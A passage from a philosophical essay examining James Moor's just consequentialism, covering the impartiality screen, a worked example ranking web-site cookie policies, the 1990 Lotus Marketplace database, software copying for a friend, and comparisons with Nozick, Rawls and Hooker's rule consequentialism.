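| People may harm others, within limits, who are unjustly harming them. | Damaging the computer of a hacker who broke into yours | Acceptable or not, depending on the limits |
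| People may harm others to protect their own security. | Locking up a neighbor who merely seems dangerous | Nobody could accept it |

The householder does the same thing in each row. She fails the test if she has to defend the last description, even though filming a burglar seems reasonable.

People can also cheat by making a description too specific. The chip company might say that its policy allows only a firm with its name, in its town, to sell defective chips, and only in the third week of March. Since no other firm will ever qualify, making this permission public would hardly add to anyone's risk.

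Gert's list deals well with both tricks. A firm's name, its town and the week of the sale do not answer any of the ten questions, so the company has to leave them out. The remaining description is of a seller deceiving buyers about a serious danger for profit, which many firms could do. The broadest description of the intruder policy has the opposite fault. It leaves several questions unanswered, including whether the person harmed was breaking a moral rule, how badly he will suffer, and whether a better lock would have kept him out.

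Moor's own description is also incomplete. "Within limits" could cover calling the police or breaking the intruder's leg. The word "unjustly" looks like a more serious problem, because Moor was supposed to explain how to find out what is unjust, and he assumed we already know. He can avoid this circularity by testing the intrusion first. Nobody could accept a policy of letting people enter each other's homes whenever they like, so the intruder acts unjustly, and we can then ask what the householder may do in response. Gert's sixth and seventh questions require this order, because we have to know whether the intruder was breaking a moral rule before we can say that the householder is preventing or punishing a violation.

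A description that answers Gert's questions would be longer than any in the table. The householder intentionally records a stranger who has entered without her consent. She has no special duties toward him, and he may lose his freedom as a result. The recording helps to prevent or punish theft and violence, and no gentler measure would work as well. Most people could publicly allow such a recording. If we change an answer, for example by making the person on film a lodger who pays to live there, the verdict may change too, and the changed answer explains why.

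The list does not completely settle how general a description should be, because people can answer its questions more or less precisely. Hallgarth includes the severity, probability and distribution of harms under the second question. If a three percent risk of injury and a four percent risk are different answers, almost every act is its own kind of violation, and asking what would happen if everyone could do it tells us very little. If the answer is only "some risk of injury", driving to work and firing a gun into the air may count as the same kind.

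Gert's second step helps somewhat, because everyone has to know about the permission and be able to follow it. Gert insisted that everyone to whom morality applies can understand what it allows. Ordinary people make mistakes and favor themselves, so they could not reliably follow a rule that depended on one percentage point. This is a good reason to avoid very fine distinctions, but it still leaves a range of usable descriptions.

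The list may also be incomplete, as Gert acknowledged. He told Hallgarth that he had added the question about emergencies because of his experience on hospital ethics committees, and he expected people in applied and professional ethics to find more relevant features.

Computing seems a likely place to find them. When Moor restated the intruder policy, he dropped the word "electronically", as if it made no difference how the householder watches her home. Yet in 1997 he had described how his telephone number, always in the printed directory for Hanover, New Hampshire, became available online to anyone in the world, along with his address and a map. He did not consider this a breach of privacy, but he thought it showed how much computers can change access to information that was already public. Similarly, a front-door camera records the mail carrier and the neighbors' children as well as burglars,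 in a form that someone can copy and search years later. People who use Gert's list can count this among the harms that the policy risks, but none of the ten questions is specifically about it.

The chip company cannot pass the test by redescribing its policy, because any honest set of answers to the ten questions will include the deception and the danger. The verdict on the intruder policy is less certain, because two careful people could answer all ten questions and still disagree about whether the householder is defending herself against a burglar or keeping a permanent record of everyone who comes to her door.

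## Screening first, ranking second

A policy can pass the impartiality test and still be a poor one. A web site that greets every visitor with the same slow, confusing page treats nobody unjustly, but its owner could do better. In 1999 Moor therefore had people compare the policies that pass by their benefits and harms. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. List the policies that people could adopt in the situation.
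2. Apply the impartiality test to each policy and remove those that fail.
3. Compare the remaining policies by how far they protect or promote life, happiness and autonomy.
4. Choose a good one.

On the last step, choosing a policy, Moor wrote that "we are not ethically required to select policies with the best possible outcomes".

People consider consequences at both the second and third steps. At the second, they apply the impartiality test by asking what would happen if everyone were allowed to adopt the policy. At the third, they ask what would happen if a particular web site or hospital adopted it. The screen matters most when a policy would have good consequences in the particular case but bad ones if everyone were allowed to adopt it.

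Let P be the set of policies on the list. For each rational, impartial judge j, let A(j) be the set of policies in P that j regards as just, and let v(j, p) be j's score for policy p, the good she expects from it minus the harm. Screening cuts P down to a smaller set, K, based on the judges' verdicts. Judge j then sets a bar, b(j), and may choose any policy p in K for which v(j, p) is at least b(j). If she had to choose the best policy, she would instead pick the p in K with the highest v(j, p). The scores differ from judge to judge because Moor declined to rank the core goods.

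### Two readings of the screen

Moor left it unclear how to combine the judges' separate verdicts into the single set K. A lenient screen removes a policy only if every judge regards it as unjust, so K contains every policy that belongs to A(j) for at least one judge. A strict screen keeps a policy only if every judge regards it as just, so K contains only the policies that belong to A(j) for all of them. The two screens differ only over policies on which the judges disagree.

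Moor's wording supports both a strict and a lenient reading of the impartiality test. He wrote that we "first require that all computing policies pass the impartiality test", and that we may then select very good policies "from those that are just". This suggests that a disputed policy is excluded, since it has not clearly passed. But between these remarks he wrote that our policies "should not be among those that every rational, impartial person would regard as unjust", and a disputed policy easily meets this condition. He began that sentence with "Clearly", so he may have meant it only as a minimum that nobody would question.

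The three cases in the same paper do not settle the matter. Moor rejected the chip company's policy because *no* rational person would accept it. He approved of the airline's exception because *any* rational, impartial person would allow it. He approved of the householder's policy on intruders because such a person *could* accept it, which seems to require only one willing judge. If Moor meant the strict screen, he needed a stronger defense of the householder's policy than the one he gave.

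The choice of screen also affects who has to make the argument. Nobody can poll every rational, impartial person, so people have to work out what such a person could think. Supporters of a policy need to find one reasonable defense to keep it under the lenient screen, while opponents need to find one reasonable objection to remove it under the strict screen. Moor put the burden of justification on people who use computers to harm others, which fits the strict screen better. But he also let impartial people weigh harms very differently, and the more they differ, the fewer policies a strict screen will leave.

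New technology widens the gap between the strict and lenient screens. A careful judge may not yet know whether a policy is just, because nobody knows what it will lead to. Her doubt is enough to reject the policy under the strict screen, but not under the lenient one.

### The six web-site policies

The six web-site policies from 1998 make a good test case because Moor discussed them before he had a separate screening step. He gave a single rough ranking, with policies 1 and 2 (erasing a visitor's files and secretly taking them) at the bottom as unacceptable. He never compared policy 4 with policy 5. He said that policy 3, the secret cookie, might involve some deception, but he didn't say whether it was acceptable. He also expected some people to prefer policy 5 to policy 6, because a visitor who has to accept or decline cookies may misunderstand what the site is putting on her disk.

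Running the 1999 procedure on these policies requires verdicts and scores that Moor never gave, so the numbers in the table are invented for illustration. Two judges, A and B, stand in for all rational, impartial people.

Suppose that under policy 2 the site searches the files it takes for signs of faults in popular programs, and helps to fix many of them. Both judges give the policy a high score but still regard it as unjust, because they would not want everyone to be allowed to take files from their computers secretly. They disagree about policy 3. Judge A thinks a secret note of someone's preferences is a harmless convenience, while judge B thinks it deceives people about what is on their own machines.

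| Policy | A's score | B's score | Do they regard it as just? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Erase the visitor's files | −5 | −5 | Neither does |
| 2. Take files secretly | 12 | 8 | Neither does |
| 3. Leave a cookie secretly | 9 | 2 | Only A does |
| 4. Leave a cookie and say so | 6 | 4 | Both do |
| 5. Leave nothing and take nothing | 3 | 7 | Both do |
| 6. Let the visitor accept or decline cookies | 7 | 6 | Both do |

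Suppose first that each judge picks the policy with the highest score. The next table shows her choice under each screen. The last column lists the policies that both judges would consider good enough if each required a score of at least 6.

| Screen | Policies left | A's highest | B's highest | At least 6 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 6 |
| Lenient | 3 to 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
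| Strict | 4 to 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Without a screen, both judges choose to take the files. Either screen rules this out. Under the lenient screen, A chooses the secret cookie (policy 3), although B considers it unjust. The strict screen removes that option, so A chooses policy 6, which has her next-highest score. B chooses policy 5 under both screens because she did not want policy 3. The choice of screen therefore matters to people who favor a disputed policy and to the visitors who would be subject to it.

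### Settling for a good policy

Even under the strict screen, the judges disagree about which policy is best. A wants to let visitors choose, and B wants to leave their disks alone. If each insisted on the policy she scored highest, they would have to keep arguing about how to weigh convenience against the risk of misunderstanding. With the bar at 6, both can accept policy 6 without either admitting that her ranking was wrong. Moor wrote in 1998 that when people have argued as far as they can and still disagree, there may be alternative policies that all of them can accept.

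The judges can screen policies without sharing a scale. Each judge only has to say which policies are good enough in her own view, so a 6 from judge A need not stand for the same amount of good as a 6 from judge B. To add their scores together, they would first have to agree on how much one point was worth, and therefore on how to weigh the core goods against each other.

The agreement depends on where they set the bar. With the bar at 7, A can accept policy 6 but not policy 5, and B can accept 5 but not 6. With the bar at 4, both can accept either policy 4 or policy 6. Moor gave no rule for setting the bar, and a company that wanted to avoid trouble could set it very low.

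Moor was not entirely consistent about how much to ask of a policy, either. A few lines after saying that we need not select the best policy, he wrote that once our policies are just we can make them "as good as reasonably possible", which sounds more demanding. Suppose a site owner only tells visitors that she uses cookies, when she could let them decline without any drawback. Her policy is just, and judge A thinks it good enough, but she could reasonably have made it better. The two remarks are consistent if Moor meant that people may stop looking for improvements when the search becomes too burdensome, but should not ignore a better policy that they already know of and that has no drawbacks. He did not say this, though he had reason to, because nobody can predict accurately what a computing policy will do, and people who had to find the very best one might never finish.

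Moor used copyright as an example of a policy that may be just without being the best. He thought the law that protects software was just, because legislators had properly enacted it and it did not unjustifiably violate anyone's fundamental rights. He also thought people might want a better law that let them copy software more freely, but he did not conclude that they could ignore the present law in the meantime.

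### Benefits that cannot buy a policy back

If judge A had given policy 2 a score of 12,000 instead of 12, either screen would still have removed it. People compare scores only among the policies in K, and policy 2 is not in K. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary puts every word that begins with A before every word that begins with B, whatever letters come next.

Moor explained this priority under the heading "The good as the enemy of the just". He imagined a company that wants to sell CDs containing personal information about a country's people. In 1990 the Lotus Corporation had planned to sell software with a similar database, which covered 120 million Americans and included their incomes and buying habits, but it dropped the plan after a public outcry. Marketers would benefit enormously from such a product. A conventional consequentialist could object that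 people might lose jobs or insurance if others misused the information, and that these harms might outweigh the benefits.

That objection depends on the facts, so the company could try to answer it by proving that its CDs would do no lasting harm. Moor thought the policy was unacceptable even if they would do none. If this company may expose people's information because the benefits seem substantial, then anyone else may do the same in similar circumstances. Others will sometimes be wrong about the benefits or careless about the dangers, so he argued that no rational, impartial person would take the risk.

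This does not mean that benefits count for nothing at the first stage. One of Gert's ten questions is which goods a violation brings about, and another is whether the situation is an emergency. Suppose that a hospital's computers are under attack and that its technicians can stop the attack only by copying files from a patient's laptop without asking. An impartial judge would then be considering a different kind of policy, one that permits secret copying in emergencies of this sort, and she might accept it. A large benefit can therefore help a policy to pass, if the judge is willing to let everyone act for the sake of a similar benefit. But once she has counted the benefit there and still rejected the policy, nobody can bring it up again at the second stage to get the policy accepted. (Very large stakes put more strain on this rule, as they do on any theory that puts rights first.)

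Moor clarified his position using the saying "The ends do not justify the means." He thought it true only if it means that good ends do not justify *unjust* means. He thought it false if it means that ends never justify anything, because nothing else could justify the means. He also thought it false if it means that good ends never justify harming people.

Moor also predicted that unjust policies will undermine their own benefits in the long run. If they always did, people who looked far enough ahead would reject every unjust policy in the ranking and not need a screen. He gave no evidence for the prediction, and his argument about the CDs works without it, because there he set the long-term harm aside.

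### When no policy passes

The screen might reject every policy, leaving none to rank. People cannot avoid this problem by declining to have a policy, because on Moor's view every act is an instance of one. If nobody makes a rule about cookies, the policy is in effect that every site may do as it likes. Moor did not discuss this problem in 1999, and the answer depends partly on which screen he meant.

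Suppose the bank with a thief in its customers' accounts can only freeze the accounts for the weekend or keep them open, and each judge follows Gert in comparing what would happen if people could adopt a policy with what would happen if they could not. A judge who rejects freezing because keeping the accounts open is better cannot also reject keeping them open because freezing is better. She has to accept at least one. The same is true of any list that covers all the possibilities, so if judges make this comparison, the lenient screen always leaves at least one policy.

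The strict screen can still reject every policy, because impartial judges may disagree about which ones are acceptable. One judge may accept only freezing the accounts, because she thinks theft is worse than a weekend without money, while another may accept only keeping them open, because some customers will need to buy food or medicine.

In Moor's simpler version of the test, a judge asks only whether she could accept a permission, without comparing it with the alternatives. She may therefore find something intolerable in every option and reject them all. This is a good reason to prefer Gert's fuller version when every option harms somebody.

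If the strict screen rules out every policy, the bank can look for more. In 1998 Moor expected that people evaluating a policy would often have to go back, clarify their concepts and formulate new policies, and he thought the core values would suggest improvements to existing ones. The bank might block large transfers but let customers withdraw enough for the weekend, which both judges could perhaps accept.

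If the bank has no time to find such a policy, it could fall back on the lenient screen and choose provisionally between the two disputed options. Moor did not propose this, but it would make sense of his two sentences about the screen. People would aim for policies that every impartial judge accepts, and if they had to settle for less, they would never use one that every impartial judge rejects.

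### Midcourse adjustments

Moor ended the 1999 paper by comparing people who make computing policies to sailors. A sailor may plot a straight course on a chart, but winds, currents and tides keep pushing her off it, and sometimes she has no chart. She expects to correct her course on the way. Moor thought policymakers should likewise expect to correct their policies, because computers will create opportunities that nobody foresaw, and people's reactions to these are just as hard to predict.

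The sailor also takes danger bearings, which are compass directions to a landmark that show when she is getting too close to a reef or other hazard. Once she has ruled out the dangerous courses, many good ones may remain, and reasonable sailors can disagree about which is best. In Moor's examples, one sailor wants the fastest passage, another wants to see a scenic island, and a third wants to work on a suntan. The dangerous courses correspond to the policies that the screen removes, and the sailors' preferences correspond to the different ways people rank the rest.

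The comparison works less well for disputed policies. A reef is there whatever sailors think, but impartial people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether a policy is unjust. If competent sailors disagreed about whether a chart showed a reef, a cautious one would go around if she had another route. A site owner can do the same when policies 4, 5 and 6 are all available.

When circumstances change, a policy may have to be screened again as well as ranked again. Suppose a site has adopted policy 4 and tells visitors that it leaves a cookie to remember their preferences. Later, advertisers learn to match cookies from thousands of sites and can follow a person from one site to the next. The notice is still true, but it now leaves out what visitors would most want to know. If the site's owner only ranked her policies again, she might give policy 4 a lower score and keep it. She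 also needs to ask whether impartial people could still accept it, because it is now a policy of leaving records that strangers can use to follow people without their knowledge. In 1998 Moor gave new consequences and new uses of technology as reasons for repeating the whole cycle of clarifying, formulating and evaluating.

Frequent policy changes make it hard for people to plan, a problem Moor mentioned only indirectly. If the restaurant that records callers' numbers changed its policy every week, its customers could not plan around it, even if each new policy was slightly better than the last. A policy-maker therefore has some reason to leave a good policy alone until she can make a worthwhile improvement, and to tell people when she does.

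### Tavani's classroom version

In his textbook *Ethics and Technology*, Herman Tavani presents just consequentialism after the traditional ethical theories, as a way to combine parts of them into one theory, and divides it into two stages. *An Ethical Analysis Framework*, a set of course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, cites Tavani for the list of core goods and names the stages deliberation and selection. During deliberation, students consider each policy as a general rule and reject those that are unjust or unethical. During selection, they weigh the positive and negative consequences of the remaining policies.

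The UMBC slides expand this into an eleven-step method, which students practice on a case about mandatory drug tests. Some of the additions fill gaps. Students must first establish the facts, list a broad range of policies, and ask who is making the decision and whom it will affect. Moor said little about where the list of policies comes from, although nobody can choose a policy that is not on it. If the site owner had never thought of letting visitors decline cookies, judges A and B would have had no policy that both considered good enough.

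Other steps depart from his theory. UMBC has students reject any policy that is "prima facie" (at first sight) unethical. Taken literally, that could rule out imprisoning a thief, which Moor wanted the impartiality test to be able to allow. Near the end, students choose the policy that is "the most ethical (fair/just/happiness-maximizing)". They must therefore find the best policy rather than a good one, and judges A and B would again argue about policies 5 and 6. This step also brings fairness and justice back into the ranking, where a student might give up a little of them for more happiness.

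The UMBC method also has students compare policies by a "goodness/harm ratio", which can favor a policy that does little good over a much better one. A policy that does 3 units of good and 1 of harm has a ratio of 3, while one that does 100 units of good and 50 of harm has a ratio of only 2, although it leaves people 50 units better off instead of 2. Policy 5, which Moor called perfectly acceptable because it does the visitor no harm, has no ratio, because calculating one would mean dividing by zero.

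## What the screen repairs in utilitarianism, and what it leaves

Moor wrote that conventional consequentialism has "well-known shortcomings", but he named only one, its insensitivity to justice. Critics of utilitarianism usually raise at least four objections. They say it can justify punishing an innocent person, ignores who gets the benefits, demands the best act every time, and needs forecasts nobody can make. Moor's theory answers some of these much better than others.

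### Four objections

Suppose a crowd is about to riot over a murder, and several people would die in the riot. The sheriff cannot find the murderer, but he can calm the crowd by framing a drifter, who will hang. If only the total benefit and harm matter, the sheriff should frame the drifter, provided nobody finds out. A utilitarian can reply that people usually do find out, and then stop trusting the courts. But that reply protects the drifter only if the secret is likely to get out.

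Under Moor's theory, secrecy does not help the sheriff, because he has to ask what would happen if everyone knew that officials may frame innocent people to prevent riots. Crowds would no longer believe the verdicts, so framing someone would not calm them, and anybody might be the next victim. An impartial person has no reason to accept a permission that endangers her and does not achieve its purpose. The screen therefore gives the right answer here, but most people would give a somewhat different reason, that the sheriff wrongs this particular man whatever would happen if other sheriffs could do the same.

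Moor did less about the distribution of benefits. Suppose a city can fund one internet project. It can give 1,000 poor households a basic connection, worth 10 units of good to each, or give 100 rich households a much faster one, worth 110 units to each. (These units already reflect that a service often does more good for people who have little.) The fast connections produce 11,000 units and the basic ones 10,000, so a utilitarian chooses the fast ones.

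Neither project takes anything from anyone, so both respect the negative rights that Moor derived from the core goods and could well pass the screen. The city need not pick the policy with the highest total, so Moor would let it choose the basic connections, but he would also let it choose the fast ones. He gave no principle that favors people who are worse off. The screen rules out harming the poor for other people's benefit, but it does not clearly rule out leaving them out.

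Moor rejected utilitarianism's demand for the best act and let people settle for a good policy. He also asked them mainly to avoid harming others, so a programmer does nothing wrong if she spends Saturday sailing instead of writing free software for hospitals. A utilitarian may complain that this asks too little of someone who could easily save a life. Moor had no settled reply because he left open whether people have a positive right to be helped.

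Moor agreed that nobody can predict accurately how computing will change, and he recommended correcting policies along the way. Weckert (2007), in *Computer Ethics*, also calls prediction hazardous, and quotes a remark attributed to IBM's chairman in 1943 that there might be a world market for five computers. Drawing on his work with Moor, he argues that people should keep reassessing a technology as it develops. They cannot judge it well before it exists, and if they wait until it is firmly in place, it may already have done much unnecessary harm.

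A utilitarian has to predict what one company's product will do. Moor's screen also requires a prediction of what would happen if every company knew it could sell such a product. But this extra forecast is easier in one respect, because it relies mostly on familiar facts about people, such as their tendency to make mistakes and favor themselves. A judge in 1990 could hardly have foreseen advertising on the web, but she could have predicted that some buyers of a large database of personal information would misuse it.

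### The Lotus database

Moor warned that the good can become the enemy of the just. Large benefits do not make an unjust policy acceptable, but they tempt people to overlook the injustice. His examples are a company that wants to sell CDs of personal information and a woman who copies word-processing software for a poor student.

The real product behind the CDs was Marketplace: Households, a $695 program for Apple computers that Lotus announced in April 1990. It contained consumer data from the credit bureau Equifax. Reason's *Secrets for Sale* explains that the owner of a new restaurant could have used it to find young, affluent people nearby. Until then, only large companies could get such information.

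Moor's figure of 120 million Americans is right. *How Computers Help Target Buyers* (Garfinkel, 1990) reported that the database held the names of 120 million people in 80 million households. The Los Angeles Times gave the figure as 120 million *households* in *Lotus and Equifax Dump Consumer Data Project* (1991), probably because it confused people with households.

Moor was also right that Lotus dropped the product after a public outcry. According to *Policy to Avoid a Privacy Disaster* (Culnan, 2019), about 30,000 people asked to be left out of the database, and the companies canceled the product in January 1991, before its release. But Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, reported that the companies also cited misunderstanding of the product and the unexpected cost of dealing with privacy concerns.

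The Lotus database was less intrusive than the CDs in Moor's example, which would give every marketer "considerable personal details" about a country's citizens. Reason notes that it contained very little specific information about individuals and sorted them into broad groups based mostly on where they lived. It left out phone numbers and offered no lists of single women or people over 65. Lotus also claimed that looking up a person's income by name would be nearly impossible. Garfinkel, in *New Privacy Threats*, adds that businesses could already get all of this information elsewhere, and Lotus would only have made it easier, cheaper and faster to use.

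A defender of Lotus could therefore say that society already allowed this kind of policy and had come to no great harm. But society had not *publicly* allowed it, because most people did not know that credit bureaus sold marketing data. When people heard about the Lotus product, thousands objected. Their response is imperfect evidence of what happens when everyone knows that a policy is allowed. Only about one person in 4,000 in the database asked to be removed, and many of the others had probably never heard of the product. At least one person who complained wrongly believed that it would reveal actual salaries. The protest shows that many people minded, but not that every rational, impartial person would have rejected the product.

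Culnan points out that customers who bought the CD controlled its data, so nobody could take a name off a disk after it was sold. Companies used to rent mailing lists from brokers, who planted fake names in them to catch customers who broke the terms. A broker could immediately remove anyone who asked from a list kept on a mainframe computer. The loss of that control gives an impartial judge a better reason to reject the CDs, one that doesn't require objecting to mailing lists in general. Moor's advice to correct policies along the way would not have helped much, because a company cannot correct a disk it has already sold.

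The Lotus case gives less support to Moor's psychological claim that good ends "somehow blind us" to unjust means. Equifax knew the product might raise privacy problems, and it conducted a privacy audit and consumer focus groups. The companies looked for the danger and still misjudged how people would react. Their mistake is evidence of human fallibility, which Moor also needed for his main argument.

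### The collateral damage argument

Moor thought that even CDs that did no long-term harm would cause what he called "collateral damage". His argument needs four premises, although he left the second one unstated:

1. If this company may release personal information because the benefits seem substantial, anyone may do the same in similar circumstances.
2. People who have this permission will judge for themselves whether the benefits are large enough and the risks small enough.
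3. People are fallible, so some of them will judge wrongly and do serious harm.
4. No rational, impartial person would accept the risk of that harm for the sake of the benefits.

It follows that no such person would let everyone release information in this way, so the company may not do it either.

"Collateral damage" is a misleading name for this, because it normally means harm that somebody actually causes. On Moor's argument, the release fails the test because of what *would* happen if everyone were allowed to do the same, even if no other company ever hears of it. A conventional consequentialist can object that the company sets a bad example, but only if someone is likely to follow it.

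This is why Moor could set aside long-term harm and still object. He stipulated only that *this* release would cause none, and other people's releases still might. The company would not solve this problem by defending a narrower policy that lets anyone release personal information if doing so will cause no lasting harm. People who followed that policy would, by definition, cause none, but they cannot tell in advance whether they are following it. They can only act on their belief that a release will be harmless, and some of them will be wrong. Because a permission has to be one that ordinary people can follow, the company must defend a policy of acting on that belief.

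The argument fails if we stipulate that no similar release by anyone would ever cause serious harm, because premise 3 is then false. It also becomes weaker if a reliable inspector can tell harmless releases from dangerous ones and every company needs her approval. Moor would then have needed another objection, and his earlier work contained one. He had argued that Tom, the secret eavesdropper, violates people's security even though he never uses what he learns. Selling the CDs would likewise immediately reduce millions of people's security, even if nobody misused the information. In 1999 Moor counted this immediate loss as a harm, but he presented it as the conventional consequentialist would, as a harm that large enough benefits might outweigh.

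Premise 4 needs more support than Moor gave it, because people are fallible about nearly everything. Householders allowed to report intruders will sometimes report innocent visitors, and airline managers allowed to ground planes will sometimes ground them over a harmless bug. Moor still accepted both permissions. To be consistent, he had to compare the harm people would do by mistake with the harm of forbidding them to act. For the CDs, this comparison supports his position, since one mistake could expose millions of people, while a ban would mainly make marketing slower and more expensive. The comparison is much closer for copying a word processor.

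### Copying for a friend

In Moor's example, a woman illegally gives a copy of her word processor to a graduate student who could not have afforded it. The student benefits greatly, and the manufacturer loses no sale. A conventional consequentialist might approve, or might warn that a university could reject a dissertation written with illegal software. Moor objected that if she may break the law to help a friend, so may everyone else, and that other laws seem "equally open to violation" whenever somebody presumes that people will benefit.

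Singer (2012), a utilitarian philosopher, describes a similar case from his own life. When he mentioned to a colleague that he would be teaching internet ethics, she e-mailed him an entire anthology on computer ethics. He would otherwise have borrowed the book from his university's library, so it seemed to him that nobody was worse off.

Moor referred his readers to two philosophers who disagreed about copying software. Helen Nissenbaum, in *Should I Copy My Neighbor's Software?* (1995), defended some copying for friends and denied that the owner's claims always outweigh the reasons for helping. Bernard Gert claimed in 1999 that it is immoral to copy software illegally for a friend. *Bernard Gert's 'Morality' and Its Application to Computer Ethics* (2002) defends his claim and argues that his reasoning also refutes other common excuses for illegal copying.

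Gert's moral rules suggest why he found the answer clear. One of them is to obey the law, so the woman needs a justification even if her copy harms nobody. She is giving a friend something useful, and Gert did not normally accept such benefits as a reason for a private person to break a rule. She is not dealing with an emergency or preventing a serious injury.

In *Intellectual property rights and computer software*, Weckert complains that writers on computer ethics usually presume that unauthorized copying is theft. He argues that such copying is not obviously wrong, except insofar as breaking the law is wrong. Gert and Moor can accept most of this. Both relied on the woman's breaking the law, so neither had to show that she takes something from the manufacturer as a thief takes a television.

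Wilson, in *Microsoft on Copyright*, challenges them more directly. He regards copyright as a merely legal right, which society grants for its good results, so violating it is wrong only if it does harm. An illegal copy harms the owner only if the owner would have been better off without it. If Microsoft could stop people from using Windows without paying, many of them might switch to an open-source system. Microsoft would then lose, because an operating system becomes more useful and valuable as more people use it. Wilson thinks there is a good chance that Microsoft gains more from illegal users than it loses.

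If so, a manufacturer may even profit from a student's copy. But Wilson is describing a situation where copying is illegal and many users pay. If everyone knew they were allowed to copy, some of those users would stop paying, and a company can't stay in business if its program is popular but nobody buys it.

A permission limited to people who could not otherwise afford the program would cost the company much less. The company would still lose some sales because people would exaggerate their poverty, but an impartial person might accept this so that poor students can write their dissertations. Moor reached a firmer verdict by describing a much broader permission, to break any law when doing so seems to help someone, which everybody has reason to fear. But if the student's poverty is morally relevant, the woman need only defend the narrower permission, and Moor did not show that *every* impartial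 person would reject it. The strict screen would still exclude her policy if even one impartial person considered it unjust, but the lenient screen might allow it.

Moor acknowledged that his argument assumed copyright law was just, but defended the assumption only briefly. The law keeps a poor student from using a program that someone could share with her at almost no cost. This limits her resources and opportunities, so the law needs a justification too. In *Software Ownership and Natural Rights*, Volkman bases the ban on uncompensated copying on a natural right to the product of one's labor. If he is right, copying without payment wrongs the programmer directly, and Moor did not need the collateral damage argument to condemn it. Someone who agrees with Wilson would instead ask whether the law leads people to write enough good software to make up for what it denies to others.

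If impartial people disagree about this, the strict screen rejects copyright law along with the permission to copy. But society needs some rule about copying, and Gert thought people could reasonably vote when a moral dispute remains. Legislators have already chosen a rule, and the woman who copies the program replaces their decision with her own. This argument seems to defend Moor's verdict better than the fear of general lawbreaking does, because it holds even if the law is flawed and the copy is harmless. It is weaker in an emergency, such as when a doctor has to copy a program tonight to read a patient's scan.

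### Ends and means

Moor accepted the saying "the ends do not justify the means" only in the sense that good ends do not justify *unjust* means. In that sense, it might summarize his objection to the woman's copying. The sheriff may take away the real murderer's freedom by jailing him, but may not frame the drifter, even to prevent a riot.

Moor dismissed the broader claim that ends never justify means by asking what else could justify them, which shows how much of a consequentialist he remained. A deontologist could answer that a woman who borrowed fifty dollars is justified in repaying it because she promised to, whatever good or harm results.

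By itself, the version Moor accepted conveys very little, because almost anyone can agree with it and then deny that their own means are unjust. When Lotus and Equifax canceled their product, for example, they still insisted that its safeguards were enough to protect privacy.

We therefore need the impartiality test to identify unjust means, and an impartial judge has to consider their purpose. The doctor who copies a program to read a scan may cite the patient's life in her defense, as long as she would let every other doctor do the same in such an emergency.

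## Side constraints, ranked principles and rule consequentialism

Moor considered good results when judging which means are just, as when a doctor copies a program to save her patient. This makes his theory harder to distinguish from others that combine rights with results. In the 1970s Robert Nozick and John Rawls had both argued for limits on what people may do for a greater good, and rule consequentialists had long judged rules by their effects.

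### Nozick's side constraints

Nozick, an American philosopher, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a legitimate state may do little more than protect people's rights and enforce their contracts. He distinguished two ways of caring about rights. A person can aim to minimize rights violations in society. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism and only replaces happiness as the goal. She can instead treat rights as side constraints, which limit what she herself may do in pursuit of any goal.

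Someone with both a goal and side constraints sets aside every act that would violate a constraint, then picks the remaining act that best serves the goal. Moor's procedure is almost the same, but he screened policies instead of acts and let people choose a good policy rather than the best one. Nozick did not insist on maximizing either, since he left open whether people must pursue any goals.

Nozick and Moor derived their constraints differently. Nozick started from the fact that people are separate. A woman may reasonably go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because she is the one who benefits. If others sacrifice her for the good of society, they benefit while she loses the only life she has. Nozick concluded that nobody may sacrifice one person for others. Moor asked what an impartial person would let everyone do, and such a person might allow some sacrifices.

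FEE, an American free-market foundation, paraphrases a case that the economist Amartya Sen raised against Nozick. A man knows that a murder is about to happen and can try to stop it only by taking a bystander's car. On Sen's reading, Nozick would allow the man to try to stop the murder but not to take the car.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, however, that Nozick argued in a later chapter that people may sometimes cross another person's boundaries without consent if they fully compensate her. A rich man could perhaps take the car and pay for it. But if the man is penniless and will probably wreck the car, he cannot compensate the owner, so under Nozick's theory he must leave it alone. Moor would almost certainly let him take it. An impartial person would rather lose a car than be murdered, and she has little reason to make the permission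 depend on whether the rescuer can pay.

### Rawls's ranked principles

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, called justice the first virtue of social institutions, as truth is of theories. Just as people must give up an elegant theory if it is untrue, they must reform or abolish an efficient institution if it is unjust. He thought justice gives each person an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override, though he admitted that he had no doubt put such claims too strongly.

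Rawls also ranked his principles of justice in a lexical order. Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* reproduces his rule for this order, under which a society may restrict basic liberties "only for the sake of liberty", and not simply to make people richer.

Moor also used a lexical order, but he ranked the stages of a decision rather than the goods. In the impartiality test, each judge weighs freedom against resources, security and the other goods as she sees fit. Suppose a chip manufacturer offers to build factories that would make everyone in a fairly prosperous country richer if the government bans online criticism of the company. Rawls would reject the offer because the ban trades liberty for money. Under Moor's theory, impartial judges may disagree about whether the money is worth a small loss of free speech, so the ban is a disputed policy rather than a clearly unjust one.

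Rawls's principles also have a narrower scope. He meant them for what he called the basic structure of society, including its constitution and main economic arrangements, and warned that they might not work for the rules of private associations. A site owner cannot use them directly to decide whether to leave a cookie on a visitor's computer, which is the kind of question Moor wanted to answer.

### Hooker's ideal code

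Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules, and judge rules by the good that comes of people accepting them. The idea is much older than Moor's theory, but one of its leading defenses came out a year after his paper. In *Ideal Code, Real World*, Hooker (2000) argued that a rule is justified if the expected value of people generally internalizing it is at least as great as for any alternative. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. People internalize a rule when they accept it and are motivated by it.

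Driver (2002), in a review of Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World*, quotes his full definition of wrongness. An act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one with the highest expected value for wellbeing, with some priority for the worst off, if nearly everyone in each new generation internalized it. Whatever it takes to get people to internalize the code counts against it. If several codes tie for best, people should follow the one closest to conventional morality.

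Hooker and Moor made similar arguments about publicity. A critic can suggest that the best code would contain only one rule, "Maximize the good", which would turn Hooker's theory back into ordinary consequentialism. According to Driver, Hooker replied that people would eventually realize everyone else was following this rule. They would expect others to kill or steal whenever it seemed best, and trust would break down. Moor objected to the CDs of personal information for much the same reason.

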